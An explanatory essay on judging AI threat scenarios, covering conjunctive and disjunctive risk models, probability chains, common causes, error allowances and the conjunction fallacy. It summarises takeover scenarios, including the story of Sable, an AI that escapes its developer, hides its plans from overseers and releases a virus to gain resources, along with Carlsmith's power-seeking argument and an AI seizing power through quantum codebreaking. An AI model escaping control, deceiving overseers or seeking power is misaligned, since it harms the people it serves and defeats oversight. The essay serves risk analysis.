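# Checking the Physical and Technical Assumptions in AI Threat Scenarios

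## What a conjunctive threat scenario is

An AI threat scenario is an account of how an AI system, or people using one, could cause serious harm. Many of the scenarios that researchers and AI companies write are *conjunctive*, meaning that they depend on several conditions all being true. One might require that a certain machine works, that the AI gets hold of it, and that nobody stops the AI in time. Unlike with a general warning, a sceptic can check the conditions one by one and compare the technical ones with known physics, mathematics and engineering.

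Scenario writing is older than the worry about AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn wrote scenarios for the US military at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as stories told by people in the future, and the oil company Shell took up the method in the 1970s. Nuclear engineers developed a more quantitative method. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the first large-scale attempt to split a possible catastrophe into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine them into a total. AI scenarios still mostly resemble Kahn's stories. Jackson and colleagues find the work on AI catastrophe mainly qualitative, with few methods for giving a scenario a probability.

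### Terms

A *scenario* is a described sequence of events that leads to a stated outcome. For example, a storm cuts the power to a restaurant overnight, the backup generator does not start, nobody comes in until the next afternoon, and the fish in the freezer spoils. For security work, the glossary of the US standards agency NIST similarly defines a *threat scenario* as a set of separate events, from one or more sources, at least partly ordered in time. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want a fuller description that covers the starting hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them (such as the backup generator) and the final harm.

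A *link* is one condition that the scenario needs to reach its outcome. The generator's failure is a link, and so is the fact that the restaurant had fish in the freezer. People tend to forget to list standing facts like the second one.

An *enabling technology* is a technology that must exist and work for a link to hold. For example, a grandmother can watch a wedding from her kitchen only if somebody's phone can send video from the church.

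*Conjunctive* means needing all of several conditions, as the restaurant story does. *Disjunctive* means needing only one of several. Spoiled fish, taken simply as an outcome, is disjunctive: a long power cut will do it, and so will a broken compressor or a door left open all night. Real disasters usually mix the two. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the simplest mixed case, in which a disaster $D$ happens if conditions $C_1$ and $C_2$ both hold, or if $C_3$ holds by itself:

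$$D = (C_1 \wedge C_2) \vee C_3$$

Engineers draw this as a fault tree. They start from the unwanted outcome and work back to its causes, using an AND gate where every cause must be present and an OR gate where one is enough. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the outcome, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The power cut, the dead generator and the empty kitchen together form one cut set, and the door left open all night is another. A conjunctive scenario is roughly one cut set told as a story that leaves out the other branches of the tree.

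That helps to explain why two people can look at the same danger and disagree about its shape. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a conjunctive argument with six links, all by the year 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power works.
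2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek such power, and cause something like a trillion dollars of damage or more.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

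Each link takes the earlier ones as given, and Carlsmith says plainly that this is one version of the worry among others.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares lists what must go right for humanity to survive, rather than what must go wrong for it to be ruined. He names three conditions: the world must leave room and time for a safe way to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a human's), researchers must solve the technical problem of making it pursue the intended aims, and the organisations that get there first must behave well. If survival needs all three, a single failure is enough for ruin. This is logically compatible with a conjunctive scenario, since "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A, or not B". Soares also concedes that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination, so the failures are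 not purely disjunctive. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that Soares had not listed another premise the argument needs, that a rogue AI would defeat humanity, and thought that premise improbable. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, replied with reasons for believing it.

The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* combines the two shapes in another way. It describes catastrophe from any one AGI project as conjunctive and relatively unlikely, but catastrophe from at least one project, across all projects and years, as disjunctive and more likely.

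The last term is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. One dry day among them doesn't show poor calibration. Extinction from AI could happen only once, so a person's track record has to come from forecasts of other events.

### Requirements, details and alternatives

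A written scenario mixes three kinds of statement. Some give a requirement, meaning a condition that must hold for the outcome to happen, such as the freezer staying warm for long enough. Others add a detail for vividness, such as the storm arriving on a Saturday. The rest pick one of several ways to meet a requirement. For example, the generator fails because it has no fuel, but a flat battery would also have made it fail.

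A reader can tell whether a statement is a detail, an alternative or a requirement by removing it and checking whether the outcome still follows. If it does, the statement is a detail. If the outcome follows only when another statement is substituted, the original is one alternative, and the scenario depends on the broader condition that both statements meet. If no substitute works, the statement is a requirement, and that scenario fails without it.

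The story of Sable, the AI in Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a good exercise. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, summarises the plot in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Sable comes to want to escape, gets copies of itself out of its developer's control, and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology until humans cannot live on Earth.

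The video makers AI in Context retold the story in 40 minutes and published a list of where their version departs from the book. In the book, Sable works on a large set of maths problems and the pandemic comes in several waves. The video simplifies or drops such plot points and the threat remains, so they are details rather than requirements. Other changes made Sable more like current systems. In the book, it reasons in numerical vectors instead of ordinary language, and it is harder to tell whether this is a detail or a requirement. If Sable has to hide its plans from people who read its reasoning, the scenario requires some way to hide them, and reasoning in vectors is one option.

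The virus looks like an alternative too, a way for Sable to get resources. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the whole plot similarly in a note on the book's website, *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they say that the story follows one arbitrary route among many to the same end. This is a fair reply to someone who attacks the virus, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that the AI could win by any route. It becomes stronger only as people describe the other routes, since nobody can check a route without a description. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* names some: different ways an AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and different points at which it might turn on people. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala grants that critics of single scenarios are right that these contain many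 specific details. A single link in a scenario can also have alternatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for an AI to outperform humans in science.

### What would settle a link

Links also differ in the evidence that could decide them.

| Kind of link | A question of this kind | What would settle it |
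|---|---|---|
| Physical law (with chemistry and biology) | Can a signal outrun light? | Established theory and the measurements behind it |
| Mathematics | Is there a fast method for this problem? | A proof, or the method itself |
| Engineering | Can anyone make the parts work together? | A working machine, or before that a resource estimate |
| Supply of materials or power | Are there enough chips and power stations? | Production figures and building times |
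| The AI's abilities and aims | Could the system do this, and would it try? | Tests of the system, so far as they carry over to real use |
| Human or institutional behaviour | Will the hospital install the update? | Past conduct, incentives and law; sometimes only the event |

A resource estimate is a calculation of what a machine or project would need, made before anyone has built it.

The kinds of assumption differ in how long an answer about them stays true. A limit set by physics is permanent and applies to every builder, whatever the budget. A chip shortage lasts until somebody builds more factories. Answers about an AI's abilities can become outdated when the next model is released. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as measures of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the system and against what. The European Union's *Code of Practice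 for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists a model's capabilities separately from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the tools, computing power and freedom from oversight that people give it). Answers about human behaviour can also change because people may read the scenario and act differently.

The following cases, from nanotechnology, quantum computing, computing power and biology, concentrate on the first four kinds, where an outsider can compare a claim with published results. This leaves out a good deal, because only the first of Carlsmith's six links depends much on whether somebody can build something. Most of the others concern the aims of AI systems and the choices of people, on which a physicist has little to offer.

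### A worked example: the quantum codebreaker

Encryption scrambles information so that only the holder of the right key can read it. Related methods let a computer confirm that a message or a software update really comes from its supposed sender. A quantum computer exploits the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer could, and a large enough one would break some widely used encryption; how close anyone is to such a machine is a matter for the section on quantum computing. In the example, an AI gains power by breaking encryption with a quantum computer. The scenario has five links:

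1. Someone builds a large enough quantum computer.
2. The machine runs long enough without fatal errors.
3. The AI gets the use of it.
4. The targets still rely on encryption that the machine can break.
5. Breaking that encryption gives the AI control of something that matters.

The quantum computer is the enabling technology. The first two links are engineering questions that depend on physics and supply. The third depends on the AI's abilities and on the people who guard the machine. The fourth is partly mathematical (which schemes resist a quantum computer) and partly institutional (how fast organisations replace those that don't). The fifth depends mostly on how the targets operate.

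The country where the quantum computer is located is a detail. Renting time on it and tricking a technician into granting access are alternatives, since either would satisfy the third link. Whether the computer itself is a requirement depends on how the outcome is stated. It is required for "an AI gains power by breaking encryption with a quantum computer", but it is only one alternative for "an AI gains power", since a stolen password might open the same system without breaking the encryption.

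### Why people write them

People write scenarios to show that a danger is possible, to plan defences, or to persuade, and each purpose requires a different standard of proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim the first purpose for their story of Sable. They write in *Resources for Part II*, another of their online notes, that the story "isn't a prediction". They think any exact guess about the path is likely to be wrong, but that a story is still useful for showing how the pieces could fit together. A scenario with this aim can succeed even if it is very improbable, but all its required links must be possible together. For example, a project could be secret or draw as much electricity as a city, but it would struggle to do both. If a required link contradicts known physics, the demonstration fails outright.

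Planners need to compare scenarios. Barak wrote about several families of bad outcomes because a remedy for one may worsen another: restricting access to powerful AI may hinder terrorists but also concentrate power in a few hands. Planners also need at least rough probabilities and some idea of the damage, because a scenario with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening can justify a cheap defence but not an expensive one. Companies that sign the voluntary EU Code commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways only at Meta and xAI. Meta pairs each outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, with a scenario and the AI capabilities that would enable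 it. None of the twelve companies published probabilities or severity scores.

A scenario meant to persuade needs the most evidence. An author who wants readers to believe that an outcome is *likely* has to support the probability of every link, or of enough alternatives to compensate for the links left unsupported. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a series of increasingly capable AI systems and ends, in one branch, with the AIs in control. It is also meant for planning, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to the US military's war games over Taiwan. Inference Magazine's reviewer thought it could be read either as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convince.

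The year in the title is part of the claim if *AI 2027* is a forecast, but only a detail if it is a demonstration that such a thing could happen. The team wanted readers to be able to check years later who had been right. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the decisive speed-up had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying, and Alexander suggested reading the result as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but a specific one can be worth working through even when it is improbable.

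## How the probabilities in a chain combine

A scenario fails if any one of its requirements is not met, so it can be no more likely than its least likely requirement. It is usually much less likely than that. How much less depends on whether the requirements tend to be met together.

### The chain rule

For three links, $A$, $B$ and $C$, the rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

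The upright bar means "given". $P(B \mid A)$ is a *conditional probability*, the probability of $B$ in those cases where $A$ has happened.

Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the chance that both happen only if the events are *independent*, meaning that knowing whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose half of all Saturdays are dry, and a man opens his market stall on half of all Saturdays. If he opens exactly when it is dry, the chance of a dry Saturday with the stall open is one in two, not the one in four that multiplying would give.

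An English court heard the same mistake in 1999, at the trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two babies. An expert witness took an estimate of the chance of cot death (the sudden, unexplained death of a baby) in a family like hers, roughly 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could run in a family and make a second death much more likely after a first. Plus Magazine recalculated with a rate of 1 in 1,303 for the first death and about 1 in 100 for a second given the first, and got about 1 in 130,000. Most of the difference comes from the higher probability of a second death, and the rest from the higher starting rate. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

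The quantum codebreaker scenario has five links, from building the machine to gaining control of something that matters. If each link had a probability of 0.8, a number chosen purely for illustration, and the links were independent, the probability of the whole chain would be $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. The scenario probably wouldn't happen, even though each link is likely.

If five links each have a probability of 0.8 but are not independent, the probability of the whole chain can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the links always hold or fail together, and 0 if exactly one link fails every time, with each failing equally often.

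Carlsmith gave his six links conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. (By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) The fourth figure is the probability that some deployed AI systems seek power in unintended ways and cause about a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith explains that this probability is much higher if we assume that people have strong incentives to build such systems and that safe ones are much harder to make. A reader who estimates how likely such damage is overall, and uses that number as the fourth figure, counts the doubts about the first three links twice.

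### Common causes

Links often hold together because one factor affects several of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the world turns out to be one of fast technical progress, where each link in the encryption chain has a probability of 0.95, or one of slow progress, where each has 0.65. Within either world the links are independent. Each still averages 0.8, but the chain is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.65^5) \approx 0.44$$

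The fast world contributes most of this total, since the chain succeeds there about 77% of the time, against 12% in the slow one. The chain rule gives the same total. Each link that holds is some evidence for the fast world, which makes the next link more likely, so the conditional probabilities rise from 0.80 to 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. Multiplying five 0.8s leaves out this updating. Carlsmith worries about this in his own estimate, because people may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises and so treat the links as less connected than they are.

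AI progress is a common cause of this kind. Better AI could make the first two links more likely by helping engineers design a quantum computer and keep its errors down. A more capable AI would also be better at getting access to the machine and exploiting whatever the machine opened up. Anyone who thinks the scenario is unlikely because it needs several advances at once should check whether one advance would lead to the others.

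Nuclear engineers face this problem with backup equipment. A single flood can disable two emergency generators, so if each fails one time in a hundred, the chance of both failing can be higher than the one in ten thousand found by multiplying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that an increased potential for these failures often adds substantially to the risk from a lapse at a plant.

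Dependence between links can also lower a chain's probability. News of a working codebreaking machine would probably make organisations replace their encryption sooner, so the fourth link is less likely given the first. If its conditional probability were 0.5 while the other four stayed at 0.8, the chain's probability would fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

A *Bayesian network* can keep track of all this. It is a diagram in which each condition is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and each point has probabilities that depend on the points feeding into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks partly because new evidence about one point updates the probabilities at the others. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use them for AI-assisted cyberattacks. When several steps depend on the same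 factor, such as the attacker's skill, they add it to the diagram as a shared cause. They say they left out some dependencies to simplify the computation. For example, more people would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to work, but their model does not include this.

### Several routes

If the outcome is simply "an AI gains power", the quantum computer is only one route to it. Suppose there is a second, independent route, also with a probability of 0.33. Adding the two would give 0.66, which is too high because it counts the cases where both succeed twice. The easier method is to work out the chance that both fail and subtract it from 1:

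$$1 - (1 - 0.33)(1 - 0.33) \approx 0.55$$

The outcome is now more likely than not, although each route by itself probably fails.

Murray and colleagues use the same formula for any number of independent routes, and warn that it does not work when routes share steps. A common cause lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds, whereas within a chain it raises the chance that every step succeeds. For example, suppose two routes both depend on whether progress is fast or slow, and each has a probability of 0.44. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.69 if they were independent, but is only 0.58 because they tend to succeed or fail together. A backup is therefore less useful, to an attacker or in a power station, if it tends to fail when the main plan does.

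Nobody can list every route, so risk modellers sometimes add a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound because some scenarios don't fit all six premises, and he suggests adding perhaps a percentage point or two for them.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities

The examples so far use exact probabilities, but usually nobody knows whether a link's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. People commonly make a best guess for each link and multiply the guesses. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show how much uncertainty this can hide in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which is about why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations.

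In the simplest example from Sandberg and colleagues, the probability that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of the nine best guesses is one in a billion. At that probability, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with the nine factors drawn at random from their ranges. The galaxy had no intelligent life in 21.45% of the runs.

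The average is still 100 in the second calculation, but it comes mostly from a few runs with enormous numbers of civilisations. In many other runs, several factors happen to be small, so their product is tiny. When the three used realistic ranges for the actual factors, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 52%, before taking into account that no one has detected another civilisation.

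For a single event, uncertainty about each link's probability doesn't by itself make a long chain less likely. Suppose each of the five links in the encryption chain has a probability of either 0.95 or 0.65, decided by a separate coin toss for each link. The chain's probability is then 0.33, the same as if every link were 0.8. The earlier figure was 0.44 because one coin toss decided all five links.

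Uncertainty about a probability matters when there are many chances for something to happen. If twenty projects each independently have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that every project carries a 10% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The average risk per project is still 5%, yet the chance of at least one disaster drops to about 44%, because in half of the cases all twenty projects are harmless. So anyone who argues that catastrophe is likely because many companies will be building AI needs to say how sure they are that the danger from each is real.

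Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 competition, applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to Carlsmith's model, using other people's estimates for the links. His headline risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the actual risk is below 3%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which here is much closer to the low estimates than the ordinary average is. A reader pointed out in the comments that the ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%, and argued that this is the number to bet on. Suppose your chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, and you have no idea which. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes it worth accepting a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn down that bet.

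The commenter is right about the single probability. But Bates's main point was that the spread of probabilities affects what you should do. He replied with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that one local electrician did terrible work, and that the yearly risk is 50% for any house he wired and about 1% for the others. The 10% average is wrong for both kinds of house, so you would want to find out who did your wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying.

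### When the argument is wrong

A calculation also has a chance of being mistaken, which its own answer leaves out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

where $X$ is the event and "sound" means that the argument about it has no serious flaw. The analyst who publishes a figure has estimated only $P(X \mid \text{sound})$.

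Suppose a physicist calculates a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will build the codebreaking quantum computer by a certain date. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is badly flawed, perhaps because the physicist has overlooked a cheaper design, and that in this case the machine has a one-in-ten chance. Then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0001$$

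That is one in ten thousand, a hundred times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The result depends heavily on the one-in-ten chance assumed if there is a flaw, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If that chance were one in a thousand instead, the total would be only about two in a million.

An error rate of one in a thousand is fair to experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed on theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heat. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead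 of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. One study found calculation errors in roughly 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

A sound argument needs all three parts to be right, so it is a chain too. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the risk of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having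 survived natural collisions for so long, but observers can only exist on a planet that has survived, however high the risk. Their corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year.

When a calculated probability is already minute, a mistake could mean that the true risk is much larger but hardly any smaller, because there is almost no room below it. Near certainty, a mistake matters more in the other direction, because the true probability could be much lower. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Most of the challenger's real chance comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. In the middle of the scale the correction is trivial, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw barely changes the codebreaker's 0.33. So this test applies mainly to claims that a link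 is practically impossible or practically certain.

The allowance for error is no reason to ignore physics, and it shrinks as separate arguments reach the same conclusion. For the Large Hadron Collider, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep the electric charge that would slow them down, because known physics makes the conditions for losing it unlikely. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers part of the gap left if the previous one fails. Three arguments that relied on the same doubtful assumption would give far less protection, because one error would invalidate them all.

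### Finding the link that matters most

Somebody with a week to investigate a scenario should spend it on the link that could change the answer most. To find it, move each link in turn from the bottom to the top of its plausible range, hold the others still, and see how far the total moves. Here are illustrative ranges for the encryption chain, with the other four links kept independent and at 0.8:

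| Link | Plausible range | Total for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the machine | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| It runs long enough | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| The AI gets the use of it | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.39 |
| Targets still rely on breakable encryption | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Breaking it gives control of something that matters | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.29 to 0.39 |

Given these figures, the week should be spent on the fourth link, finding out how fast organisations are changing their encryption, even though the quantum computer is the more exciting subject.

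In a pure chain, how much a link can change the total depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. Doubling a link from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the total, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth. Murray and colleagues similarly don't estimate how much AI would improve an attacker's chances at a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because there is so little left to gain. In the galaxy calculation, the dominant factor is the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature and still found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

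The ranges have to reflect the real uncertainty, because a range that is too narrow hides the link that deserves attention. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, his 5% estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A link also matters less when other routes lead to the same outcome. If an AI could gain power in a second, independent way with a probability of 0.33, ruling out the quantum route would lower the total only from 0.55 to 0.33.

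Testing one link at a time can still miss the most important question, because a common cause changes the probabilities of several links at once. In the example with two worlds, learning that progress will be slow lowers the probability of the encryption chain from 0.44 to 0.12, and learning that progress will be fast raises it to 0.77. No single row of the table covers as wide a range, so the pace of progress would be worth investigating before any of the five links.

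## Why a detailed scenario seems likelier than it is

By the chain rule, adding a condition to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, but readers often find the more detailed scenario likelier. "An AI will shut down a country's power grid" sounds far-fetched, yet it starts to sound plausible when the story includes a disgruntled engineer, a reused password and a very cold January. The longer version can't be likelier, because whenever it comes true, the shorter one does too. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a combination of events likelier than one of the events in it the *conjunction fallacy*.

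### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students at the University of British Columbia a short description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about social justice and went on anti-nuclear marches. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Most students (85%) chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

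Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge how well each answer fits the description. Linda doesn't seem like a bank teller, and making her a feminist improves the fit. When they left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked "bank teller" as likelier than "feminist bank teller".

They then tried several ways of making the rule obvious. They changed the first answer to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, and 57% of students still rated the combination higher. When they asked which answer people would rather bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination. Of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same mistake. One participant conceded that the rule was valid but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

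People who know a subject can still judge a more detailed scenario likelier than a less detailed one. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one problem, the patient was a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such problems, the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time.

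Scenarios about the future produced a similar pattern. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some students saw only the event, and others saw it with a cause attached. That July they asked the same kind of questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The students judged the flood in this table, and the forecasters judged the other two events.

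| Event in 1983 | Average estimate | The same event with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

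One group of forecasters gave a higher probability to an invasion and a diplomatic break together than another group gave to the break alone. The first estimate was more than three times the second, even though the break could also have happened without an invasion.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out an advantage of this design: nobody could have taken the bare event to mean a break in relations *without* an invasion, because the people who rated it had never seen the invasion mentioned. But the design also allows a kinder interpretation, in which a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might have answered 0.14% and then, on being reminded, honestly raised the figure. In that case the bare estimate was too low because of a lack of imagination. The experiment doesn't show which estimate was worse.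 It does show that the two are inconsistent, since anyone who gives the pair a 0.47% chance must give the break in relations at least that much.

### What a cause adds

Tversky and Kahneman also told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, an unrelated man, Mr G., was the one over 55. Each fact was as likely as before, but the two were no longer connected, and the error rate fell to 29%.

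A motive can also make a crime seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the possible police findings by likelihood. Only 23% thought it likelier that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the killing was said to be to stop the employee from talking to the police, even though that excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises people's estimates when they find it believable but would not have thought of it themselves.

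They suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely it is that both happen. In the codebreaker scenario, an AI with the use of a working machine could probably break into something important. A reader who agrees has estimated only the fifth link, but may let that high probability raise their estimate for the whole chain, even though most of the doubt lies in the earlier links. People seem to raise their estimate towards the conditional probability, but not all the way to it. In a percentage version of the heart attack question, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one.

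People overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, even when no story connects them. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment from *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) in which people chose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of events. They could win the first bet by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or the second by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, though its chance is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, against 0.50 for the first. Most also preferred the first bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, though that bet has a better chance, 0.52.

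People seem to start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little for the other six. They therefore overestimate the chance of outcomes that need every step to succeed, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that need only one of several things to happen. The bets show which way people err but little about how far, because the chances differ by only two percentage points.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, warns against averaging the probabilities of the events in a scenario. If three independent events each have a 70% chance, the chance of all three is 34%, and adding a fourth such event lowers it to 24%. Someone who averages would say 70% both times, and would raise the estimate if the fourth event were nearly certain. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about Peter, a college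 runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. Almost half rated a fast second half together with a finish under four minutes as likelier than either event, a result that averaging the two probabilities can't produce.

### Describing an outcome in parts

In all these examples the extra detail made the event narrower. People can also judge an event more likely when a longer description leaves the event unchanged. For example, they give "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" a higher probability than "death from natural causes", although both cover the same deaths.

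To explain this, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If $s(A)$ is the support for $A$, the judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

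Suppose a bride wonders whether the caterer will be late. If lateness has a support of 2 and punctuality has 8, she puts the chance of lateness at 2/10, or 0.2. Then her sister mentions roadworks, a van that won't start and a wrong address. The event is still "late for any reason", but its support has risen to 4, so she now judges its probability to be 4/12, or 0.33. We can't tell from the theory which estimate is better, because she may have been too calm before or too worried afterwards.

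When people judge two possibilities, the probabilities they give add up to 1. With more than two, people tend to judge each one against all the rest lumped together, so each gets full attention in turn and the total goes above 1. This happens even when people have no reason to take the mention of a possibility as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler chose each person's question by the last digit of that person's phone number, so someone whose number ended in 3 had to guess what share of couples have three children. The percentages still added up to more than 100.

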